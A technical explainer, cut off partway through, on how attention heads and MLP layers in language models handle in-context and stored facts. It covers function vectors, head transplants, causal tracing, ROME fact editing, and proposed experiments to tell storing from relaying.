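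Reciting a passage is a different task from recalling a fact such as Tyson's job, and Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro did not test factual recall. They also removed at least 24% of the heads in every experiment, whereas the parametric list contains about 10% of Llama's. Factual recall therefore quite possibly depends on fewer heads than recitation does. But the drop in closed-book recall after removing the 100 parametric heads doesn't show that removing a different set would have less effect. To test that, a researcher could exclude those heads and search for another 100 whose removal lowers closed-book recall as much without affecting unrelated tasks.

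## Moving head outputs from one prompt to another

Ablation tests whether heads are necessary for an answer. Researchers can test whether heads are sufficient by moving their output from one prompt to another. Kahardipraja and colleagues did this with task heads and parametric heads. If the labels are right, moving the output of task heads should transfer the question being asked, and moving that of parametric heads should transfer the model's stored information about a person.

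### From examples to a vector

The method comes from work on few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples and the model must infer the task. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model may answer "Yellow". Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether a single vector could replace the examples. They gave the model the examples followed by a dummy word, "Plum", and recorded the residual stream at the last arrow after a middle layer. Then they ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the residual stream at the arrow with the recorded vector. Over 18 tasks, this kept about 80% to 90% of the model's accuracy with the examples in its prompt. Without the vector, it reached 10% to 20%.

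The vector could override examples in the prompt. When the examples demonstrated one task and the vector came from another, the model performed the task the vector came from in 77% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair of tasks.

The residual stream combines the output of every head and MLP layer up to that point, so this experiment can't identify which heads matter. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for them. For a task $t$, such as giving the opposite of a word, they averaged each head's output at the last token over a set of prompts $P_t$:

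$$\bar{\mathbf{z}}^h_t = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} \mathbf{z}^h(p)$$

They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts. A head's score is how much this raises the probability of the correct answer $y$ on the shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$:

$$\text{effect}(h) = P\big(y \mid \tilde{p},\; \mathbf{z}^h := \bar{\mathbf{z}}^h_t\big) - P\big(y \mid \tilde{p}\big)$$

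In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 448 heads, they took the ten heads with the highest average score over many tasks. The function vector is the sum of what these heads, $\mathcal{A}$, add to the residual stream on average:

$$\mathbf{v}_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} W_O^h \, \bar{\mathbf{z}}^h_t$$

Todd and colleagues gave the models prompts without examples and added this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network. GPT-J's accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. The researchers counted only test words that the model had answered correctly when given ten examples, so the figures measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. Adding the same layer's averaged residual stream instead raised GPT-J's accuracy to only 9.5%, so selecting specific heads helped a great deal.

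The same antonym vector produces a different answer for each word, so it can't contain the answers. It must cause later layers to compute the antonym of the given word. This fits another finding by Todd and colleagues, that the vector has little effect when added in the late layers, where too little of the network remains to carry out the task.

How a model builds such a vector is less clear. According to *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, each example contributes a small signal about the task, and the function vector is roughly the sum of these signals, with more weight on the clearer examples. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) makes a similar conjecture but describes the mechanism as poorly understood.

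### Separate heads instead of a sum

Kahardipraja and colleagues use the term "function vector" for the output of a single head on a single prompt. They neither average over prompts nor add heads together. Each selected head receives its own recorded output, multiplied by a scaling factor $\alpha$:

$$\mathbf{z}^h_{\text{recipient}} := \alpha \, \mathbf{z}^h_{\text{donor}}$$

The researchers record a head's output on one prompt, the donor, and insert it into another, the recipient. They insert it at the last token of the recipient prompt and again at every token the model generates.

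| | Hendel and colleagues | Todd and colleagues | Kahardipraja and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What they record | The residual stream after one layer | The outputs of 10 to 100 heads | The outputs of 40 or 50 heads |
| Average over prompts | No | Yes | No |
| How they insert it | In place of the residual stream at that layer | As one sum, added at one layer | In place of each head's own output |

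Averaging a head's outputs across prompts keeps only what the prompts have in common. This helps isolate a task, but it would ruin the test of parametric heads. An average over prompts about hundreds of people's birthplaces would preserve the task of giving a birthplace but lose the information about each person. For task heads, an output recorded without averaging may contain information about the donor's biography as well as the question.

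### Moving a question

For the task heads, Kahardipraja and colleagues used their biography dataset. The donor prompt was Vladimir Vapnik's biography followed by one of four questions, such as "At which date was he born?" They recorded the outputs of the 40 task heads at the end of this prompt and inserted them into a run on another person's biography with no question after it.

With Tim Berners-Lee's biography and the question about education, Llama began its reply with "The Queen's College", and Mistral replied that he had studied there. Average recall rose from 18.00% with random heads to 94.75% with task heads in Llama, from 9.50% to 88.50% in Mistral, and from 7.50% to 88.00% in Gemma. For each question, the table gives recall in percent for random heads, for all 40 task heads, and for only those task heads that also rank as strong in-context heads.

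| Question | Llama | Mistral | Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date of birth | 19 / 97 / 77 | 6 / 97 / 86 | 2 / 99 / 22 |
| Place of birth | 25 / 97 / 93 | 10 / 95 / 74 | 12 / 83 / 82 |
| Education | 6 / 98 / 96 | 2 / 89 / 43 | 3 / 89 / 74 |
| Profession | 22 / 87 / 73 | 20 / 73 / 72 | 13 / 81 / 54 |

The random heads score above zero because the model sometimes repeats the biography, and the repeated text may include the answer. This probably also explains why Llama's random score is higher for place of birth than for education. In the published examples, the biography gives the place of birth in its first sentence and the education later, and the model generates only a short reply.

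The right answer on the donor prompt was Vapnik's date of birth, but the models gave the date in the recipient prompt's biography. The transplanted outputs therefore specify what to look for, and the rest of the network finds it. This is good evidence that many in-context heads interpret the question, as Kahardipraja and colleagues had suggested after the ablation tests.

It is less clear how much of the question the heads convey. The four questions ask for a date, a place, an institution and an occupation, and a short biography usually offers only one or two candidates of each type, so a signal meaning only "give a date" would work nearly as well as one meaning "give his date of birth". Testing questions with the same type of answer, such as place of birth and place of death, would show which kind of signal the heads carry.

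The recipient prompts also contain no question of their own to conflict with the inserted one. In this respect, the test is easier than Hendel and colleagues' test with conflicting examples. The model could also have answered some of the questions from memory, so this test is worth repeating with counterfactual biographies.

### How much the strong in-context heads explain

Using only the task heads that are also strong in-context heads lowers average recall to 84.75% in Llama, 68.75% in Mistral and 58% in Gemma. The drop varies widely by question. In Gemma, recall falls from 99% to 22% for dates of birth, but only from 83% to 82% for places of birth. The omitted heads must therefore matter much more for recalling dates of birth than places of birth.

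The birth-date result suggests that heads outside the strong in-context group can be essential for conveying a question. A researcher who kept only the heads with the highest difference scores would miss them.

Using fewer heads also weakens the intervention as a whole, though, so a scaling factor that suits 40 heads may be too low. This can't fully explain Gemma's results, because it still answered birthplace questions after the same reduction, but it could account for part of the drop on the other questions. Leaving out an equal number of randomly chosen task heads would show how much.

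### Moving a person's facts

Kahardipraja and colleagues gave the parametric heads a harder test. For each model, they took 1,000 examples it could answer correctly closed-book and turned one random fact about the donor into an unfinished statement, such as "John Backus was born in". They recorded the parametric heads' outputs at the statement's last token. Then they inserted those outputs while the model processed a question about someone else, such as Helena Bonham Carter's occupation, and checked whether the answer was right for the donor. In this example, Llama answered "computer scientist", which is correct for Backus.

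| Model | Random heads | Parametric heads | Scaling factor for parametric heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | 6.68% | 38.84% | 2 |
| Mistral | 12.95% | 44.04% | 1.25 |
| Gemma | 6.79% | 34.77% | 3 |

In the Backus example, the unfinished statement is about his birthplace and the question is about an occupation. If the heads had carried only the name of his birthplace, the model could not have answered "computer scientist". The same thing happened when Kahardipraja and colleagues recorded the heads' outputs in Mistral on "John Steinbeck worked as" and inserted them into a question about where Paul McCartney was born. The model answered "Salinas, California", Steinbeck's birthplace.

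Such cases can't be rare exceptions, even if the two facts sometimes match. Suppose the statement and the question each ask for one of the four facts at random, so they match a quarter of the time. If the transplant always worked for matching facts and otherwise did no better than random heads, Llama's recall would be

$$0.25 \times 100\% + 0.75 \times 6.68\% \approx 30\%$$

The actual figure of 38.84% exceeds this limit, as do the figures for Mistral and Gemma. Under that assumption, some of the successes must come from pairs with different facts.

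The parametric heads' output therefore contains information about the donor that the model can use to answer several questions. It might contain several facts, or something closer to the person's identity, from which later layers recall the fact. In either case, the facts could be stored outside these heads.

### Why facts transfer less well than questions

Averaged over the three models, the task heads gain 78.75 points over random heads, and the parametric heads gain only 30.41. Part of the gap arises because the parametric heads' outputs have more to accomplish. The task heads' outputs only have to select one of four kinds of information, and the recipient biography supplies the answer. With the parametric heads, the prompt about Helena Bonham Carter doesn't contain Backus's occupation, so it has to come from the inserted outputs or from what they cause later layers to recall.

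The insertion also has to outweigh the model's correct answer about Bonham Carter, whereas the inserted questions had nothing to outweigh. The question still names her, and all the other heads and the MLP layers still process her name. Kahardipraja and colleagues kept only facts that the model could recall, so it could already produce that answer.

Kahardipraja and colleagues tried 90 combinations of scaling factor (nine values from 1 to 3) and number of parametric heads (10 to 100), and picked the best one on a development set of 25 examples. Searching this way tends to favour settings that happen to suit those few examples. Llama's recall fell from 45.69% on the development set to 38.84% on the test set, although Mistral's rose from 40.02% to 44.04%. The researchers tuned the random heads in the same way, so the comparison between parametric and random heads is fair in that respect.

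Gemma's best factor, 3, was the highest tested, so a larger one might have worked better. But tripling a head's output probably takes it outside its normal range. Success at that strength shows that the output can push the model towards the donor's fact, but not that the head has that much influence in an ordinary run. Mistral's result is the most convincing of the three because its factor of 1.25 is much closer to normal. The same caution applies to the task heads, which needed a factor of 2 in Llama and Mistral and 3 in Gemma. Factors that were too small didn't change the response, and factors that were too large made the text incoherent.

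Transplanting the outputs of 50 parametric heads worked best in all three models. Using all 100 heads on the list did no better on the development set, so the transplant provides no evidence that the lower-ranked 50 are parametric. It also can't show what any single head contributes, because it inserts all 50 outputs together.

### Partial credit for wrong answers

Recall counts matching words, so it makes the parametric result look slightly better than it is. For example, the dataset lists the architect Santiago Calatrava as having studied at the Technical University of Valencia. After the transplant, Mistral's answer was that the mathematician Hans Zassenhaus had studied at the University of Valencia and the University of Madrid. That answer contains three of the four words in "Technical University of Valencia", so its recall is 0.75, even though the University of Valencia is a different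 university.

A reply can even get credit when the transplant has no effect. If the donor studied at the University of Helsinki and the model correctly answers that the recipient studied at the University of Cambridge, the shared words "University" and "of" give a recall of 2/3. Some of the 7% to 13% score for random heads probably comes from such overlaps. Subtracting that score removes some of this credit, but not the credit for near misses that the transplant causes, as with Calatrava.

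Counting how often the model gives the donor's fact, the recipient's fact or something else would be more informative. Many answers matching neither fact would suggest that the insertion often disturbs recall without transferring anything. Partial credit is less of a problem for the task heads, because the model can copy the exact answer from the recipient biography.

### How task heads compare with few-shot heads

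Kahardipraja and colleagues' task heads do a similar job to Todd and colleagues' function-vector heads, but they get the task from a question rather than from solved examples. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extended Todd and colleagues' method from examples to instructions. It found usable function vectors in both cases, but the heads involved were only partly the same. Results on few-shot prompts therefore suggest what task heads might do but do not test them directly.

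#### Copying examples or representing the task

A simpler explanation of few-shot learning is that induction heads copy patterns from the examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, by Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt, compared these heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common. In the other five, the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the two scores are correlated. In most models, the typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90% to 95% of all heads.

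This correlation can make ablation results misleading. Removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy, but some of the removed heads were also function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt kept the top 2% of function-vector heads, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads did in models with more than a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy considerably.

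They had selected the function-vector heads for their effect on few-shot answers, which gave these heads an advantage in a test of few-shot accuracy. To limit this advantage, they scored the heads on 26 tasks and tested accuracy on 19 others. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads without a causal search, by how far their output on a task deviates from its expected value. Of the ten heads selected this way, 7 to 10 stayed the same when the prompts changed.

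In the Pythia models, induction heads also appeared earlier in training than function-vector heads, after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps compared with about 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, and Yin and Steinhardt found no case of the reverse. They suggest that copying may be a first step towards the more abstract mechanism, though they did not test what happens to function-vector heads if induction heads never form.

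The same kind of exclusion would help to separate the effects of task heads and retrieval heads, since those two lists could also overlap.

#### Recognising the options or choosing between them

In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) divide few-shot learning into two parts. If the examples label film reviews "positive" or "negative", the model has to recognise that the answer is one of these two words and learn which reviews get which label. A head that adds 3 to the logits of both words helps only with recognition, while a head that raises the logit of "positive" and lowers that of "negative" for a favourable review helps the model choose the right label.

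Yang and colleagues ranked the heads in Llama-3-8B by these two abilities and removed the top 3% of each group. Without the recognition heads, the share of replies that gave an allowed label fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Without the learning heads, this share fell by only about 10%, while accuracy fell by about 30%. The model still usually gave an allowed label but chose the wrong one more often.

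In classification prompts without examples, inserting outputs from recognition heads restored much of the accuracy, and inserting outputs from learning heads restored less. When the task was to write a film review with a given sentiment, also without examples, the learning heads' outputs produced better reviews, as judged by another language model. A failed transplant therefore doesn't show that the heads do nothing, because the task may not need what they provide.

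In the biography experiment, task heads may convey only that the answer should be a date, which is close to recognition, or they may convey more specifically that it should be a date of birth. The four biography questions can't show which, for the same reason that a classification test with one reasonable candidate per label couldn't.

Yang and colleagues also criticise studies of this kind, including Kahardipraja and colleagues', for measuring how much a head contributes without explaining how. They consider explanations based on heatmaps too shallow to support causal claims. This is a fair objection to the map of in-context and parametric heads across layers. It is less fair to the transplants, which change the computation and measure the effect on the answer. (Yang and colleagues also cite Yin and Steinhardt as having found a strong overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads.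 The paper reports little or no overlap among the top heads, only correlated scores.)

#### Two meanings of "parametric"

Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, looked for function-vector heads in six models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Two were ordinary transformers, two were state-space models, which carry information forward in a running summary instead of attending to earlier tokens, and two were hybrids. The researchers used 17 tasks that require recalling a fact, such as naming a country's capital, and 16 that require understanding a text, such as detecting hate speech or judging sentiment.

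A few heads had most of the effect on the memory tasks, while the effect on the text tasks was spread over more heads. The top heads for the two kinds of task overlapped little in every model except Mamba-1.4B. Wang and colleagues then added each top head's average output to prompts without examples. In the hybrids, this helped mainly when the heads were in attention layers. It had little effect on Mamba2, a state-space model, even on memory tasks. Results on text tasks fluctuated, and Qwen2.5-1.5B did worse with the added outputs.

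A function vector for capitals is an average over many countries, which removes most of what distinguishes France from Poland and leaves the instruction to give a capital. In Kahardipraja and colleagues' terms, the heads that carry this instruction are closer to task heads than to parametric heads, even though the model then answers from memory. The results above therefore don't show that parametric heads are easier to find than in-context heads.

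The text tasks are not retrieval-augmented generation either. Judging whether a review is positive requires a decision about the whole text, whereas answering "firefighter" requires finding one word and copying it. Wang and colleagues also point out that the links between inputs and answers are noisier in the text tasks. That noise may make the average output represent the task less well, and the effects would then look weaker and more scattered even if just as few heads were involved.

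## Testing whether a head stores a fact or only carries it

The name "parametric head" suggests that such a head keeps facts in its own parameters. In their abstract, Kahardipraja and colleagues write that these heads "store entities' relational knowledge". Later in the paper they conjecture something weaker, that the heads contain information about the subject, which may or may not include the answer. For the closed-book question "What has Mike Tyson worked as?", at least three mechanisms would fit their results:

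- The head stores the fact. Its own matrices, $W_V^h$ and $W_O^h$, turn the vector for "Mike Tyson" into one that raises the logit of "boxer".
- The head relays the fact. MLP layers add "boxer" to the residual stream at the last token of Tyson's name, and the head copies it to the end of the prompt.
- The head relays the name. It brings over only the information that the question is about Tyson, and later layers use this to look up "boxer".

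The difference matters when correcting or deleting a fact, because the parameters to change are in the head if it stores the fact, and probably in MLP layers if it only carries the fact.

### Why ablation and transplants can't decide

Removing the head lowers recall of "boxer" in all three cases, because the model loses the fact, the copy of the fact or the name it needs to look the fact up. Relevance doesn't distinguish these cases either, since a head's relevance score also depends on what later layers do with its output.

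The transplants have the same problem. The outputs that made Llama answer "computer scientist" could have contained John Backus's occupation or only his identity. Both explain the result equally well, even though the outputs came from a statement about his birthplace, which seems to favour identity. *Summing Up the Facts*, by Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, showed that a head can extract an attribute the prompt doesn't ask for, such as "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". A set of such heads would pick up Backus's occupation from a statement about his birthplace.

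Another example from Kahardipraja and colleagues is just as ambiguous. They recorded the outputs of Llama's heads on the prompt "Julie Gardner was educated at" and inserted them while Llama processed a question about the occupation of the computer pioneer Konrad Zuse. Llama answered that Zuse was "a British-born American television producer, writer, and director". Gardner is a television producer, but neither prompt was about nationality. The extra details could have come from a bundle of facts about her, from her identity, or from a stock phrase about television producers.

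A head's direct contribution to the logit tells us more. Let $\mathbf{m}$ be everything that MLP layers have added at the last token of Tyson's name before the head reads it, and let $\mathbf{n}$ be the rest of the residual stream there. Leaving aside normalisation and the attention weight, the head's direct term for "boxer" from that token is

$$\mathbf{u}_{\text{boxer}} \cdot W_O^h W_V^h \,\mathbf{n} \;+\; \mathbf{u}_{\text{boxer}} \cdot W_O^h W_V^h \,\mathbf{m}$$

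If the head stores the fact, the $\mathbf{n}$ term should be large. If it relays a fact from the MLP layers, the $\mathbf{m}$ term should be large. If it relays only the name, both should be close to zero.

### Causal tracing

The case for MLP layers starts with Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They introduced causal tracing, which restores clean activations in a corrupted run to find which ones bring the answer back. It takes three runs:

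1. In the clean run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and the researchers record the residual stream at every token and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors of the subject's tokens, "The Space Needle". The model usually no longer answers "Seattle".
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one recorded vector, at one token and one layer. The rest of the computation continues from there.

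The effect of a restored vector is the increase in the probability of the correct answer:

$$\text{effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. When Meng and colleagues restored only what MLP layers add at that token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

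They then repeated the restoration but kept the MLP outputs at the subject's last token fixed at their corrupted values. Restoring a vector from the lowest layers now had little effect, while restoring one from higher layers worked almost as well as before. The vectors from the lowest layers had therefore helped only because higher MLP layers processed them. Fixing the attention outputs at their corrupted values did not produce this pattern.

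Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers recall properties of the subject, and that attention heads in later layers relay those properties to the end of the prompt. Their experiment shows that the MLP layers matter, but it can't show what they add. The noise removes the subject's name, so restoring a vector that only identifies the Space Needle would bring back "Seattle" just as well as restoring one that already contains "Seattle".

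### Editing a fact in an MLP layer

To test their conclusion, Meng and colleagues changed facts with a parameter edit called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). They treated the second matrix of an MLP layer, $W$, as a memory that returns a value vector for each key vector. The key $\mathbf{k}_*$ represents the subject. It is the average input to $W$ at the subject's last token, taken over texts in which different random words precede the name. An optimiser then searches for a value $\mathbf{v}_*$ that makes the model give the new answer, such as "Paris", with a penalty for changing what it predicts after "Space Needle is a". The new matrix is

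$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(\mathbf{v}_* - W\mathbf{k}_*)\,(C^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*)^\top \mathbf{k}_*}$$

where $C$ describes how keys vary in ordinary text and helps to keep other memories intact. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $\mathbf{k}_*$ cancels the fraction's denominator and leaves $W\mathbf{k}_* + \mathbf{v}_* - W\mathbf{k}_* = \mathbf{v}_*$, so the layer now returns the new value for this subject.

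Across 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL, the edits made the new answer more likely than the true one in nearly every edited prompt and in 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edits should not have affected, the true answer remained more likely in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edit. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he collaborated with "a fellow physician". The edits worked best in the middle layers at the subject's last token, where causal tracing had also found the largest effects. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that these layers store facts.

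However, the optimiser can settle on any vector that produces the new answer, even if the model represented the old fact differently. A successful edit therefore shows that an MLP layer can supply a fact to the rest of the network, but not that the original fact came from that layer.

### Does tracing predict where edits work?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the link between tracing and editing for individual facts. The two had agreed when averaged over many facts, but individual facts varied a lot. In GPT-J, tracing located many of 652 facts outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and its successor MEMIT usually make their edits.

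For each fact, they compared a layer's tracing effect with the success of an edit at that layer, measured as the increase in the new answer's probability divided by the largest possible increase. The correlation was −0.13 in layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero in most other layers. A regression on the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

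Those percentages overstate the case against tracing. Edits in every tested layer except the last scored above 96% on average, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the variation explained by the choice of layer was probably the difference between the last layer and the others. But the high scores can't fully explain the result, because Hase and colleagues report similar results with other success measures, editing methods and models.

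They also tried four other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and amplifying one. Tracing was most useful for predicting the success of Fact Forcing, which trains the model to give the correct answer even when noise is added to the subject, as it is in causal tracing. Even then, the choice of layer predicted success far better than tracing did.

One possible explanation is that an edit can change the answer without removing the old fact. Suppose one MLP layer adds 5 to the logit of "boxer". An edit in another layer that adds 8 to the logit of "dentist" changes the answer without lowering the logit of "boxer". Tracing could then be right about where the fact is, even though an edit works just as well elsewhere. Likewise, if editing a parametric head made the model call Tyson a dentist, that wouldn't show that the head had stored "boxer".

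Researchers have drawn different lessons from the mismatch. In a study of recall published the same year, Geva and colleagues took it as a reason to study how a model retrieves facts as well as where it stores them. Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, use MEMIT, which spreads an edit over several layers, because earlier work had reported that facts are distributed. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a single layer is too coarse a unit for dividing up a network. None of these responses gives a reason to treat a successful edit as evidence that the edited layer stores the fact.

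### What heads add to the recalled fact

Geva and colleagues, in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how information moves from the subject to the answer. When they blocked attention from the last token to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words at earlier layers lowered it by 35% to 45%. The last token therefore seems to receive the relation first and then information about the subject.

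They next used the logit lens to examine the subject's last token. In the upper layers of GPT-2 XL, close to half of the 50 highest-scoring words at that token also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers there cut this share by about 88%, while switching off attention in the same way cut it by less than 30%. This suggests that MLP layers add many facts about a subject to its last token, and later heads could then relay those facts.

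But the heads do more than copy the top word in the subject's vector. In 68.2% of the prompts, the model's answer was the highest-scoring word in the output of at least one attention layer. In the subject's vector, the same answer ranked about 1,000th on average, though a few very low-ranked answers could have inflated this figure. The heads must therefore select the answer from many other attributes or supply part of it themselves.

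Geva and colleagues tested for the second possibility by examining the heads' parameters without running a prompt. With $E$ as the matrix of token vectors, they computed

$$G^h = E^\top W_O^h W_V^h E$$

which gives a score for every pair of input and output tokens. If "boxer" is among the ten highest-scoring outputs for "Tyson", the head's matrices connect the two without any help from MLP layers. They found such a connection in 30.2% of the cases where attention had extracted the answer in GPT-2 XL, and in 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL these connections were spread over 150 heads, mostly in the upper half of the network, and some heads held hundreds of them.

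This is the best direct evidence that heads store facts. Its strength depends on how many heads the search covered. With 25 heads in a layer and about 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, random matrices would produce a match for a given subject token in about 25 × 10/50,000 = 0.5% of cases. If the search covered all 1,200 heads, the figure would be about 24%, although chance would not explain why the matches were concentrated in the upper layers. The method also uses raw token vectors, whereas a head in a running model receives vectors that earlier layers have changed. A missing connection therefore doesn't show that a head stores nothing, and a connection in $G^h$ may not matter when the model runs.

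Geva and colleagues came close to separating stored facts from relayed ones by giving later attention layers the subject's vectors from an early layer, before the MLP layers had added most of their information. Fact extraction fell by up to 50%. Much of it therefore depended on processing at the subject's position, but the rest could have come from the heads' own matrices or from information already in the early vectors.

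*Summing Up the Facts* makes the distinction between storing a fact and carrying it less clear. Chughtai and colleagues applied single heads in Pythia-2.8B to the processed vectors of many subjects. One head returned the right sport for several athletes but no sport for Stephen Hawking. The head probably doesn't store a separate fact about each athlete. More plausibly, it has learned a general rule for converting whatever the earlier layers represent about a person's sport into the word for it, which would still make its parameters essential to the answer.

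Researchers have found heads that draw on the subject, heads that draw on the relation, heads that draw on both, and MLP layers that raise the scores of answers of the right type. Since these contributions add up, a model could combine several mechanisms, with one head supplying the answer "boxer" from its own matrices and another relaying it from an MLP layer.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

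The view that attention heads move information and MLP layers recall facts is still common. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) states that interventions confirm MLP layers as the main place where a model adds facts, but the supporting studies it cites are from 2023, and one is by Geva and colleagues. In an idealised example from *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026), MLP layers first combine "Michael" and "Jordan" into a feature for the person, and then retrieve facts such as "plays basketball". A result showing only that MLP layers matter could reflect either step.

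The strongest challenge to the view that attention only carries facts comes from *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), which switched off attention and MLP outputs in several model families. In Qwen-based models, recall depended mainly on early attention layers, and the paper recommends that editing methods for these models target attention more than MLP layers. That advice assumes that locating where a model recalls a fact shows where to edit it, a link Hase and colleagues failed to find. Early attention might also matter because it combines the tokens of a name, without storing any facts. The paper explores two possible explanations, how the models split subjects into tokens and their architecture, but doesn't settle the cause.

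Some of the best evidence that heads relay names comes from text that models have memorised. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) trained transformers on random synthetic facts written in natural language. The heads learned to represent which sequence the model was processing, regardless of position, and the MLP layers turned that representation into features for predicting the next token. On this account, a head's output selects which memory the MLP layers use. This account may not apply to Tyson's occupation, because knowledge about a real person comes from many different texts, whereas a random fact can't be inferred from anything else.

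Different models may recall facts in different ways. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), a theoretical paper, constructs small transformers that select the right answer for a subject and a relation. In one, attention only averages the two tokens, and an MLP selects the answer. Another has no MLP and uses one attention head per relation to select the answer. Both give the right answers, so correct recall alone can't show which component is responsible. Training might still strongly favour one solution.

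Friedman and Song examined how activity in the MLP layers of Gemma-2-2B changes when an edit changes a fact. They used a transcoder, a second network that approximates the MLP layers with a large set of more interpretable features. Over 500 edits, about 14% of the active features in the edited model rose by more than a noise threshold, while about 3% of those in the original model fell by more than that threshold. Single features rarely had much effect on the answer. When an edit moved the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, the features that disappeared were concentrated at the last token of the prompt in layers 15 to 25. These late features could be looking up the city from a relayed name or responding to "Paris" after heads had delivered it. The results also depend on edited prompts, on which the transcoder was less accurate.

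### An experiment that would separate the three

Kahardipraja and colleagues do not settle how parametric heads work with MLP layers, but their layer map gives some clues. A head in the first few layers reads Tyson's name before most MLP layers have processed it, so it can relay little except the name. A head in the last few layers is more likely to deliver the answer itself, because few layers remain to look anything up. The label "parametric" could therefore cover heads with different roles.

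A direct test could adapt the frozen-MLP experiment of Meng and colleagues:

1. Ask the model closed-book what Tyson worked as. Record every parametric head's attention weights and its direct term for "boxer".
2. Ask the same question about Tim Berners-Lee, an engineer, and record the MLP outputs at the last token of his name.
3. Ask about Tyson again, but replace the MLP outputs at the last token of his name with those recorded for Berners-Lee. Keep the attention weights from the first run, so that the heads still read from the same tokens. Measure the heads' direct terms for "boxer" and "engineer".
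4. Ask about Tyson once more with his name left intact. This time, fix the MLP outputs that follow the head at the last token of the prompt to their averages over questions about many people's jobs. This removes what those layers contribute about Tyson in particular.

The three mechanisms predict different results:

| What the head does | Direct term for "boxer", normal run | After the swap at Tyson's name | After fixing the later MLP outputs |
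| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stores the fact | High | Stays high | "Boxer" keeps most of its lead |
| Relays the fact | High | Falls, and "engineer" rises | "Boxer" keeps most of its lead |
| Relays the name | Near zero | Stays near zero | "Boxer" loses most of its lead |

The main difficulty is that MLP layers also help to combine "Mike" and "Tyson" into one person. If the swap destroys this information, a head that stores the fact will also fail and look like one that relays it. The researcher should therefore start the swap at later and later layers and use a simple classifier to check whether the vector still identifies Tyson. Only at layers where it does can the result be informative. If the heads' support for "boxer" falls there and their support for "engineer" rises, they were relaying the fact. If the name and the support for "boxer" always disappear together, the experiment can't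 distinguish storing from relaying.

Another test takes less work and adds one step to the existing transplants. The researcher would insert the heads' outputs from the statement about Backus while holding the later MLP outputs at the values they have for the other person. If the model still answered "computer scientist", the heads must have supplied the occupation, whether they stored it or relayed it. If the answer disappeared, the model probably needed the later MLP layers to look it up. Inserting the early and late parametric heads separately would show whether the two groups behave differently.

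Either test should produce separate results for each head and each type of fact before any averaging. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a head often has several unrelated functions, so one that stores some occupations might relay birthplaces without storing them.

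## Making retrieval heads copy, and tracing an answer to its source

Whether a parametric head stores a fact is hard to test because the fact could enter the network in many places. Retrieval heads are easier to test because their supposed source is a word in the prompt. If such a head copies whatever it attends to, forcing it to attend to an arbitrary phrase should make the model write that phrase. Kahardipraja and colleagues tried this with an attention-weight edit, which changes how strongly a head attends to chosen tokens during one run without changing the trained parameters. They then used the same heads for source tracking, which determines whether an answer token came from memory or the passage and, if it came from the passage, where in the passage it came from.

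### Pointing heads at a poem title

They took entries from their biography dataset, left out the question, and inserted the title of one of ten famous poems at a random position. One entry then placed Jimmy Wales's birth "in the vibrant city of The Road Not Taken Huntsville". Nothing in the prompt asks about poetry, so an unedited model should be unlikely to write the title.

The edit applies at the last token of the prompt and again at every token the model generates. It changes the scores that each retrieval head gives the title's tokens before the softmax:

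1. Add 5 to the score of every token in the title.
2. Multiply the result by 1,000.

An example with invented scores involves the title "The Raven", treated as two tokens, and a head that would normally attend to the first token of the prompt.

| | "The" | "Raven" | First token of the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original score | −2 | −6 | 8 |
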